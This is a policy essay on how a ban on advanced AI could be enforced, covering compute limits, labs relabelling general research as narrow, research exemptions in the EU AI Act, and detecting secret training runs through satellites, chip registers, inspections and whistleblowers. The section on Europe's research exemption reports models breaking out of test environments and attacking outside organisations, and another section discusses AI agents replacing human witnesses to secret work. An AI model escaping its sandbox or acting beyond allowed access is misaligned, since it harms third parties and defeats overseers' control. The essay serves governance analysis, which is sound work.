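The obvious fix is to lower the limit as methods improve. MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it, and either the United States or China can block approval. A deadlock would restore the old, higher limit. A treaty could instead lower the limit automatically every year unless the council voted to keep it.

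An early draft of the California bill that Newsom vetoed covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Such a rule would keep up with the technology without amendment, but a developer would have to predict a model's performance before training it. Later versions of the bill used a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations.

A falling limit gets steadily more intrusive. To offset a yearly tripling in efficiency, MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 4 × 10^21 after five years, which would forbid training runs that a university could now do without telling anyone. The amount of hardware that people may keep unmonitored would also have to shrink, from sixteen H100s to fewer than two after two years and less than one after three, when the rule would begin to affect powerful home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments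 could monitor consumer machines, and think it would be wrong to try.

That is their main reason for also restricting research into better methods. In the invented example, a 10^24 limit lasts six years if efficiency triples annually, but 26 years if restrictions cut the yearly gain to 30%. No other fix makes the limit last as long. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some research limits. These would also be among the hardest parts of a ban to defend in an American court, and they might fail suddenly, because a single idea can greatly reduce the computation needed. The transformer cut it by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of average progress, and another idea as good could appear with little warning.

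Legislators could instead combine several measures. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for pre-training and a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning. A ban could also follow the European example and let officials add models that fall below the threshold but perform alarmingly well in tests. These additions would catch some models that a single threshold misses, and a higher basic threshold would keep the ban from covering as much ordinary work.

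But a combined rule loses some of the simplicity that makes a compute limit attractive. Officials would have to decide which kinds of post-training count and which test results are alarming, and companies would dispute both. Arguing about particular models and named tests is easier, though, than arguing about what general intelligence is. Because the tests would come after training, when a dangerous model might already exist, the compute limit would still have to be low enough to prevent most such models from being trained.

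## Relabelling general research as narrow

Almost every proposed ban would leave narrow AI legal, so that people could still use it to diagnose diseases or design drugs. Critics think this permission would undo the ban. Narrow and general systems run on the same chips and use many of the same methods, and the same engineers can build either. If a law depends on what a project is for, a laboratory can comply by relabelling, which means continuing prohibited research under a permitted name, purpose or legal category.

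General research can be labelled narrow without anyone lying. When researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, their paper was mostly about machine translation. Their largest model, trained on eight chips in three and a half days, set a record for translating English into German. The same design now underlies nearly every general-purpose model. A ban that exempted narrow applications would have allowed the work, and an official who read the research proposal carefully would have had no reason to object.

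### Forms of relabelling

In the crudest method, a laboratory replaces "general intelligence" with "office automation" on its website and trains the same model. This defeats only a law that relies on the developer's stated purpose, and few laws do. A jury may infer that a man with a kilogram of cocaine, scales and two hundred small bags meant to sell the drug, even if he says it was for personal use. MIRI's draft goes further and assumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is aiming at superintelligence.

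A laboratory could also divide a project into parts that each look harmless. One team might work on long-term memory for a customer service program, another on planning for a delivery firm, and a third on software that lets such programs share what they learn. American law already forbids a similar tactic in banking, where banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Since 1986 it has been a crime to split up a deposit to avoid the report. Split research would be harder to detect, because somebody would have to understand all the parts to see what they would make together, while deposits only need to be added up.

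A company can also build a narrow product from a general model. OpenAI made GPT-4b micro, a model that redesigns proteins, by taking a scaled-down version of its general model GPT-4o and training it further, mostly on protein sequences. It is a real tool for biologists, and the narrow label is accurate. Under a ban, though, a company could use a series of such products to justify training the general model they are built from. Work on the narrow model can also teach its developers something about training general ones. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* reports that larger protein models trained on more data improved predictably, much as language models do.

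Finally, a laboratory can claim, again perhaps truthfully, that its work belongs to an exempt category such as safety, science or defence. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them from the companies' safety teams, trained AI systems on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. By 2022 OpenAI had used this method to make a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose answers people preferred to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This safety research also helped turn chatbots into a business. A defence label is harder to deal with because secrecy rules stop most outsiders from checking it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, excludes AI for military and national security purposes, according to INNOQ's summary, *Article 2*.

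### Hard cases

A protein-structure model is a fairly easy case. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold takes the sequence of amino acids in a protein and predicts the shape it folds into. It can't write a letter or plan a robbery, however it is prompted. People drafting a ban can ignore the argument over whether predicting molecular shapes is one task or several, because the model has none of the abilities that supporters of a ban fear.

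However, general systems can now do related work. In 2026 the biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, before its release and with OpenAI's biological safety filters switched off. The model did very well at running protein-design workflows and reproducing published biological AI tools, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. So even where a specialised tool does a job better, a general model may be able to build a copy of that tool.

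A company could truthfully call a general model a protein-design tool if it can design proteins. Doing a narrow job is no evidence that a system is narrow, so a regulator has to ask what else it can do. Specialist models may not be much better at these jobs. OpenAI's life-science model GPT-Rosalind scored 75.1% on a test of biological data analysis, against 73.2% for the general GPT-5.4, according to prg-sh. If that gap is typical, fewer companies will build narrow models, and exempting those models from a ban will preserve fewer of AI's benefits than legislators expect.

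A driving system can be built on a general model even though its task seems narrow. Drivers meet situations that nobody planned for, such as a police officer waving them onto the pavement, and developers have tried using general models to handle these. In 2024 Waymo described EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Google's general-purpose Gemini. A regulator could tighten the exception MIRI's draft suggests for self-driving cars by requiring the finished model to do nothing but control a vehicle, and by forbidding the developer to start from a general model. Both conditions are easy to write down, but they might make the car drive worse.

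Coding assistants are the worst case for a law based on purpose. A company could sell its assistant only to programmers, as a tool for writing code, but an AI that writes and runs its own programs can also analyse a firm's accounts, operate laboratory instruments, break into a network and do much of the work of AI research. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent that uses Gemini models, has made Google's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the language models inside AlphaEvolve itself. A ban that exempted software tools would therefore exempt the ability that most worries its supporters.

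A theorem prover can be a narrow product even though the method used to train it also improves general models. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It writes its answers as proofs in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check, so its operators could restrict it to producing proofs. It learned by trial and error, with a proof checker verifying which attempts had succeeded. Developers use the same kind of training, on mathematics and programming problems, to make general models reason better. At the 2025 Olympiad, general models from OpenAI and Google solved five of the six problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

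A system can be narrow even if the research behind it is general. Inspectors can test a finished product's abilities fairly well if they look beyond its stated purpose. But to classify the research, they would have to guess where a method will lead, and even Google's translation researchers could hardly have guessed in 2017 where theirs would lead.

### What earlier relabelling achieved

AI researchers have changed the name of their work before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that the field had failed to deliver what it promised, and funding for it survived at only a few British universities. American funding also shrank in the 1970s, recovered in the early 1980s, and fell again after the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987. Many researchers stopped saying "artificial intelligence" and described their work as machine learning,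 informatics or pattern recognition. The British government also used a different name when it resumed funding the field in 1983, "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

Researchers made important discoveries during the lean years. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a neural network design called long short-term memory, which Google used in its translation service from 2016. For much of the time in between, few people had the chips or data to get much out of it. This suggests that small groups can keep working on ideas under any name, while large projects need someone to fund them openly. It is weaker evidence about how researchers would behave under a ban, because the funding bodies had only lost interest and researchers didn't risk prison for continuing.

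The American pause on gain-of-function research is a closer parallel because the government wanted to stop particular experiments. In October 2014 it suspended funding for work that scientists could "reasonably" expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. This halted 21 projects, though the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later let ten continue. Case-by-case review replaced the pause in December 2017.

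In 2016 NIH officials warned EcoHealth Alliance, a research charity that shared its grant with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, that its plan to build hybrid coronaviruses might fall under the pause. EcoHealth replied that it didn't. The NIH agreed and let the work continue, on condition that it stop if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. In 2021 the NIH told Congress that mice infected with one hybrid had become sicker than mice infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. EcoHealth disputed the charge. Scientists still disagree about whether the experiments were gain-of-function research.

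The NIH knew about this project, since it had read the proposal and was funding the work. The dispute was about which category the project belonged to. That depended on what the researchers could reasonably expect, and they knew more about that than the officials did. The tenfold limit was a better rule because a laboratory can measure growth, although the NIH still relied on the laboratory to report it. Regulators also couldn't identify risky work by its size, because a few people and some mice were enough for a discovery that might have been dangerous. AI research differs from virology in this respect only as long as a dangerous system needs a large training run.

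The third precedent is the most discouraging. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for making medicines and vaccines. It did make some, but it employed tens of thousands of people, many of whom worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, a plant that nominally produced pesticides and fertiliser had ten 20,000-litre fermenters for growing anthrax if war came. Western governments had suspicions but got their first detailed account only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

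A false label therefore protected an enormous project for more than fifteen years. Satellites could photograph the buildings but couldn't show what the fermenters were for. Biopreparat had two advantages that a private company under an AI ban would lack. Its own government was behind the deception, and the convention gave no other country the right to inspect it. Biopreparat is strong evidence that a state can disguise a big programme, but much weaker evidence that a company could do so in a country that enforces its laws.

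### Europe's research exemption

A current dispute in Europe shows why the scope of a research exemption matters. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google said that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks like these, but it doesn't apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service.

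Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent has entered service because it escaped from a test, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An unnamed European Commission official told the same reporters that the Commission won't enforce the EU AI Act during testing, but that it does apply once a model escapes and affects the European market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

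The exclusion also has an exception for testing "in real world conditions". *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the Act uses this phrase for temporary trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval, that gather data on how well a system works. An accidental break-in at a real company hardly fits that definition, even though the phrase alone seems to cover it.

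The Commission made a broader argument to Soares, that a developer's duties last "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This argument is strongest for a model that the company eventually sells. But *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) reports, citing OpenAI's technical account, that an internal research model had the largest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. Andrš thinks the Act may cover such models anyway.

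Pistillo, who works at the evaluation group Apollo Research, sets out how the EU AI Act might apply to systems that developers keep in-house. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU, but it exempts AI that developers build and use for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads "sole" strictly, so a model with any other use doesn't qualify. He also distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product, which the Act covers once the system is in service.

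The Act defines neither scientific research nor product research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from European chemicals law. There, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. This suggests judging a project by its scale and purpose. By that standard, training a small model to misbehave in order to study it would count as scientific research, as would training models to find out how they work inside. Work that makes a company's models more capable probably wouldn't, even if the company called it basic research.

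No court has ruled on any of this. The AI Office, which enforces the Act for the Commission, has asked developers whether they run models in environments the models can't break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December 2026 or January 2027, and fines could reach 3% of annual sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

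An exemption for research makes sense in a law about products, because a product usually can't hurt customers before it goes on sale. Supporters of a ban fear that an AI system could do damage from inside the laboratory, so a ban that copied the European exemption would not cover the period that matters most. Legislators can avoid this by making the ban apply from the start of training, even if the developer plans no release. They should also attach duties to the company, not just to each model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a developer can say it has shut down the offending model and is using a different one.

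### The test used for chemical weapons

Chemistry has the same problem as AI research, since many poisons have legitimate uses. Thiodiglycol is used in ballpoint ink, but it can also be turned into mustard gas in one step. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with this through the general purpose criterion. It treats every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons. The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

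That last condition makes relabelling much harder. An ink maker can say its thiodiglycol is for ink, but the amount it holds must also be reasonable for making ink. The criterion also covers unlisted chemicals. The nerve agent Novichok wasn't on the convention's schedules of controlled chemicals when Russian agents used it in Salisbury in 2018, but its use as a weapon was still illegal. Member countries added it to the schedules the following year.

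An AI ban could copy this wording, forbidding AI development except for listed purposes, and then only if the kind of system and the resources used to build it suited the purpose. AlphaFold 2, whose creators shared a Nobel Prize, gives an example of how much computation can suit protein structure prediction. It trained for about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. Those chips could have performed at most about 7.5 × 10^21 operations in that time, which is below the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft. A company that said it needed 10^25 operations to predict protein structures would be asking for over a thousand times as much. An inspector could also ask why a protein model needed novels and court judgments in its training data.

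The comparison is less reliable for AI than for ink. Chemical engineers know roughly how much thiodiglycol a tonne of ink takes, but nobody knows how much computation a good protein model should take. The protein model ESM3 used more than a hundred times as much computation as AlphaFold 2, for legitimate reasons. Some permitted purposes also justify almost any amount of computation. A company that wants to build the best possible coding assistant needs a huge model with very broad training. For such purposes, the ban would have to limit the system directly, regardless of why the developer wants it.

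The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which contains a similar criterion, but still built an anthrax plant under the cover of making fertiliser. The plant's ten fermenters were plainly inconsistent with that purpose, but nobody could apply the criterion without access to the plant.

### MIRI's controls on research

MIRI's draft agreement relies much less on a project's purpose. It restricts four kinds of research according to what the results would do. The first is better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would make models much more capable or much cheaper to develop. The second is methods for training across scattered sites or otherwise evading the agreement's limits. The third and fourth are advances in making and designing AI chips. Research on a specific application stays legal as long as it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". The transformer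 would not have qualified for this exemption if anyone had known in advance what it could do.

Scher and colleagues also define AI very broadly, because they say a treaty that covered only machine learning might encourage researchers to look for routes to superintelligence that it didn't cover. Their treaty would allow medium-sized training runs to use only methods on an approved list, so inspectors who found an unfamiliar method in one would have evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

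A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would sort restricted research into two classes. Governments would monitor "controlled" research and make it available for review. They would forbid "prohibited" research, as well as funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. The publishing ban would conflict with free-speech law in the United States. The division could redraw the boundaries as methods changed, but the United States or China could veto the changes. Researchers could ask the division for a ruling before they started. Some organisations whose work was hard to distinguish from restricted research would have American and Chinese auditors on site.

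The draft gives safety research no blanket exemption. Its exceptions to the cap on training runs could cover safety evaluations, but it otherwise judges safety work by its effects, like any other work. Research into how models work internally would normally be legal, but a safety technique that also made training far cheaper would be restricted whatever its inventor intended. This closes the loophole but delays some of the research the ban is meant to allow time for. The division would have found the method OpenAI used to improve on GPT-3 a hard case, and a cautious official might well have blocked it.

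These controls have the same weakness as the gain-of-function pause. Officials must predict what research "would" achieve, and only experts in the field can make a decent guess. The division would have to recruit those experts from the same small group it regulates. It would also build up a record of forbidden discoveries, because the draft requires each country to set up a secure channel for reporting accidental ones. The draft requires the technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both the American and Chinese governments, so a researcher's report of a much cheaper way to train AI would reach the two governments best able to use it.

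### Size, spending and staff

Defenders of a ban reply that renaming a project doesn't make it any smaller. Scher and colleagues count 199 authors on the paper describing DeepSeek-V3 and 470 contributors to GPT-5. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff in total. A warehouse-software firm that hired several hundred of them, rented tens of thousands of chips and spent a billion dollars on one training run would look suspicious. The limits on training runs would apply whatever the firm said the run was for, because they are based only on the number of operations.

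This reply seems right for large projects in countries that enforce the law. It is much weaker when a government runs the project itself, as Biopreparat shows. It also fails for small projects. Scher and colleagues concede that an attempt to develop a different kind of machine intelligence might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Such a project would leave officials no unusual spending to look for.

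| Kind of work | What it takes | Would a new name hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, and new training methods tested on small models | A few people and ordinary computers | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Approaches to AI that don't use deep learning | Possibly the same | Yes, until they need more hardware |
| Safety research that also makes models more capable | Anything from one person to a large laboratory | Often, because the label may be true |
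| A general model sold for one job, such as coding | A large model | Only until somebody tests what else it can do |
| Training a new frontier model | Thousands of chips, hundreds of staff and a great deal of money | No, unless a state protects it |

Relabelling an idea does less harm than relabelling a training run, as long as the idea needs a large run before it becomes dangerous. A small team can invent something like the transformer and call it translation research, but turning it into a frontier model still takes more chips than any translation project could plausibly need. The team would also have trouble explaining why its work mattered. A paper that presents a breakthrough in general learning as a slight improvement in warehouse scheduling will attract fewer readers and recruits.

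A ban that relies on stated purposes is therefore open to relabelling, but drafters can avoid this design flaw by limiting training runs, testing finished systems for what else they can do, and refusing any blanket exemption for research. Small-scale research would still be a problem, because governments would have to either leave it alone and accept that methods will keep improving, or supervise thousands of scientists whose work is mostly harmless. If a handful of people could build AGI on ordinary computers, they could relabel their work whatever legal categories the ban used.

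## Whether secret work could be detected

Officials can visit a known laboratory and dispute how it labels its research, but they can't do that with a project they don't know exists. Their chance of discovering a secret project depends mostly on its size. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Repeating it in a year would take about 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, as much electricity as a fair-sized town uses, a large building, hundreds of skilled staff and more than a billion dollars for the chips alone. Testing a new idea on a small model takes a few people and an ordinary computer, so it would be much harder to detect.

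### Electricity and buildings

The largest AI data centres are too big to miss. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest in November 2026 was New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic and which can power about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of computing hardware. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

Epoch AI estimates the size of these sites from satellite images, building permits and company statements, and about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. The method also works in China. In November Epoch AI revised its estimate for Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, from 184 MW to 170 MW. It estimated the site's computing capacity as equivalent to 81,000 H100s, the chip that analysts use as a standard unit. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better than a private research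 group using public sources.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says analysts look for very large halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and cooling towers with big circular fans. A similar hall with only lorries around it is probably a warehouse. The method works best for sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Images don't show the chips inside, but a series of them shows how fast construction is going. The report found that company announcements didn't always match what was at the site.

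Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that these methods stop working for sites smaller than about 10,000 H100s, which draw roughly 10 MW. A site of that size needs industrial cooling that looks out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. Electricity records also become less useful, because many ordinary businesses use as much power as a small data centre.

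The 10,000 figure rests largely on one test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every site above 10 MW and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that nobody could completely rule out a state deliberately hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide.

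### Where the chips go

Sales records could lead inspectors to sites that satellites miss, because few companies can make AI chips. The chips depend on ASML's machines, TSMC's factories and a fast kind of memory that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce. TSMC also dominates the packaging that joins the memory to the processor. According to Scher and colleagues, most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process that probably only two or three plants can run. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore count most new chips as they left. China is a growing exception. Its Horinger site runs on more than 100,000 Huawei chips, which other countries could count only if China let them.

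MIRI's draft agreement would track each new chip from the factory until it was installed in a monitored building, and would halt production at any plant where inspectors couldn't track the chips. Every member would have to find the chips it already had within 120 days. Each member would give the agreement's technical body a register of every group larger than 16 H100s, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

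Rapid growth makes part of this job easier. The world's AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so about two thirds of the capacity at the end of that year was less than a year old and the sellers' records were fresh. But Epoch AI also finds that the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so every year without a register leaves far more chips to trace.

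Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could therefore have at most about a million chips, and it would probably have fewer, since many of the untraced chips probably belong to small firms with nothing to hide. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

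Even a register that missed only 1% of 20.2 million chips would leave a worrying gap. If each chip was as fast as an H100, the missing 200,000 could together repeat Grok 4's training in about ten weeks. Nobody could close a gap that small by studying company accounts, because the sales estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Inspectors would need the manufacturers' own lists and would then have to inspect the chips in person.

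### What sixteen chips can do

MIRI's draft would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. An H100 in ordinary use performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, which is 40% of its top speed at standard precision. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so sixteen chips produce

16 × (4 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

in a year.

By the 6ND formula, that is enough to train a language model with 13 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens, somewhat more data than Meta used for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in 2023. The same chips could repeat the training of the protein model AlphaFold 2 in less than a week. Training GPT-3, the best-known language model of 2020, would take about a year and a half. DeepSeek-V3 would take 16 years and Grok 4 about 2,500. A small group could do useful science and build a chatbot that would have astonished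 people in 2019, but it couldn't come near the frontier by repeating what the large companies did.

The table extends the calculation to larger groups of H100s. The last column shows how much Scher and colleagues think satellites and aircraft would help foreign inspectors find a group of each size.

| H100s | Time to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP | Time to match Grok 4's training | Would satellites and aircraft help? |
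|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 5 months | Yes |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years | Yes |
| 1,000 | 4 weeks | 40 years | Somewhat |
| 100 | 9 months | 400 years | No |
| 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years | No |

Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen chips would take two years, rather than the five years in the table, because they assume faster, less precise arithmetic and better use of the chips.

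About 80 H100s can reach MIRI's compute limit within a year, but satellites can reliably find only clusters of about 10,000. Outside observation therefore can't enforce the limit. Enforcement against such small clusters depends on chip records and on people who disclose the work.

How much hidden work matters depends on how far the limit is below what a dangerous system requires. Suppose that training a dangerous system takes 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need eight years, and if other countries had a 30% chance of finding it in any one year, they would have a 94% chance over the eight. But after a hundredfold gain in efficiency, which might take from under two years to five, 1,000 H100s could train the same system in under ten months. Other countries would then have a smaller cluster to find and much less time to find it.

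### Inspectors on site

Once inspectors know where a group of chips is, they need to know what it is doing. Under MIRI's draft, they could work inside the data centre, install cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and have the operator's declared jobs rerun to check that the results match. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With current methods, training a model takes much faster connections than running one, so chips on slow connections can answer customers' questions but can't easily train a large model. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

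Monitoring known sites looks manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could control these sites even if their monitoring methods fell short, since cutting the power always works. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, start from pessimistic assumptions and still think countries could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of their schemes would require new monitoring hardware in data centres and a facility, trusted by both sides, to check sensitive computations without exposing them. Nobody has built either at the necessary scale.

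Several other tools aren't ready. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five more years to develop chips with built-in monitoring that a government couldn't secretly defeat, and longer to get them into data centres. Until then, foreign inspectors would have to be there in person. But the draft allows less physical access at military and other sensitive sites, with more automated checks to make up for it. This concession is understandable, but a rival would most want to inspect those sites, and the automated checks don't work yet.

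Testing what models can do is also at an early stage. MIRI says that AI is improving faster than evaluators' ability to test it, though a slowdown might let evaluators catch up. Inspectors can therefore measure the size of a training run much more reliably than they can judge what the resulting model can do.

### Inspections at short notice

MIRI's draft allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites, modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. After credible information about a violation, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search anyone who left. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, far too few to search at random, so inspectors would need a good lead for each one.

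The draft lets the United States and China each block inspections of their own territory, which is a serious flaw. Its executive council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and those two countries are initially its only members. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. To adopt that rule, the draft would have to enlarge its council or bar the country under suspicion from voting. The other country would learn something from a veto, but not whether the building contained chips or missiles.

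American and Chinese intelligence agencies would also run their own checks, using the technical body's findings. These checks may be the most realistic part of the scheme, because neither government would trust an international agency to watch the other.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so suppliers' records could reveal an undeclared site. Inspectors could also compare a finished building with its plans, as nuclear inspectors do, to check for extra rooms. Baker and colleagues think that spreading training across many small sites would make inspections less effective, but that chip records and whistleblowers could still expose it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* goes further and calls it highly unlikely that anyone could keep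 such an operation secret.

Large purchases leave financial records as well, and banks, auditors and investors would normally notice a billion dollars' worth of chips. Yet only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include financial intelligence. It would be most useful against private companies, because a government can pay for a secret project out of a secret budget.

### Files and ideas

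Three kinds of prohibited or dangerous work would leave much less to find than a new training run does.

Models with published weights are already on many computers, and inspectors have no way to count the copies. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 fits in the combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory of sixteen H100s, so people could run it on an unmonitored group of that size. They could also train it further on those chips, reaching MIRI's limit on such training, 10^23 FLOP, in about six months. Training beyond that would break the rule, but it would happen on unmonitored hardware that they were allowed to own. A ban can realistically stop people from running thousands of copies or making very large changes, but the other risks from published models will already exist when it begins.

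Companies also have unreleased models, such as the OpenAI research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. The public may not know that such a model exists, and its owner can copy it as easily as any other file. However, running it for thousands of researchers takes a large data centre, and under the draft the operator would have to declare what the chips there were doing. Scher and colleagues admit that inspectors would find it much easier to notice a new model being trained than to tell whether an old one was doing dangerous work, such as AI research. Under their slower route to an agreement, the United States and China would exchange confidential reports every year on their most consequential systems, including what these can do. A full ban should require such a list at the start, when staff who know about an omission are still around to report it.

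Research into better methods is the hardest to detect because it may need little hardware, so inspectors have to monitor people instead. MIRI's draft would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers and keep track of where they work. This is manageable if only a few people matter. In 2025 David Luan, then the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with the computing power to build a frontier model. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a good idea could come from any of them or from someone who doesn't attend.

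Governments could also pay researchers to work on something else. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre in Moscow funded civilian projects for weapons scientists, partly so that they wouldn't sell their skills abroad. The projects kept them employed and in touch with foreign colleagues, who would have had some idea of what the scientists were working on. But an interviewer can't make a researcher reveal an idea, and an idea developed at home leaves no trace until the researcher writes it down, tells a colleague or tries it on a computer.

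### Fewer people to report a violation

Whistleblowers can help detect secret work at any scale. A large secret project needs researchers, electricians, cooling engineers and suppliers, any of whom may come to think it is dangerous. MIRI's draft would forbid retaliation against people who report violations, void any contract terms that silence them, and offer them and their families asylum.

AI agents could weaken this safeguard by doing work that people now do. Suppose that each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, and that they all decide independently. The chance that at least one of n people reports it is

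1 − 0.99^n.

If each person on a secret project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is over 99% with 500 people, 39% with 50, and about 10% with 10. The true chances are probably lower, because colleagues influence each other's decisions and a government would choose people it considered loyal. But the comparison shows why replacing nine tenths of the staff with software agents, which can't be offered asylum for reporting the project, could make detection much less likely.

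This danger is still limited in late 2026, because agents can't yet run a research programme without people to correct them. Running many agents also takes a lot of chips, so a project that replaced its researchers would be easier to find through its data centre, which people would still have to build, supply and cool. Losing witnesses would matter most for detecting small research groups, which have little hardware to find. If five people with a few hundred chips could do the work of a hundred researchers, both the witnesses and the physical evidence would nearly disappear. A ban that relies on whistleblowers should therefore start before agents can replace researchers in this way, and should restrict the use of existing models for AI research.

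### Nuclear and biological weapons

Nuclear arms control is the encouraging precedent. A bomb programme needs uranium or plutonium, which give off radiation, and big specialised plants to produce them. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared sites, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues. Even so, before the 1991 Gulf War its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site without discovering that Iraq was trying to enrich uranium. Their job was to check the material Iraq had declared. In 1997 the agency approved a protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared material too, in countries that accept it.

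Biological weapons are much harder to detect. A weapons programme can start from a test tube of microbes and use the same equipment as a vaccine factory. United Nations inspectors had sweeping powers in Iraq from 1991, but Iraq didn't admit to producing biological weapons until 1995. By then the inspectors had traced imports of nearly 40 tonnes of medium for growing microbes, far more than Iraq's hospitals could have used. The Soviet programme was even larger, and other countries learned its details only from a defector.

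A data centre with 100,000 H100s is at least as easy to find as a uranium enrichment plant, and chips, unlike uranium, can't be mined. At this scale AI resembles the nuclear case, except that the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work, and an operator can switch between the two very quickly. Inspectors therefore have to watch continuously instead of visiting a few times a year.

From about 10,000 to 100,000, the closest comparison is Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. Inspectors could monitor declared sites closely but might miss a site that a determined government had not declared. This is a serious but limited problem for a ban meant to delay AGI, since a secret project of this size would be slow and would run a growing risk of discovery. It is far more serious for a ban that must never fail, and no verification study has shown how to eliminate the risk of missing a site.

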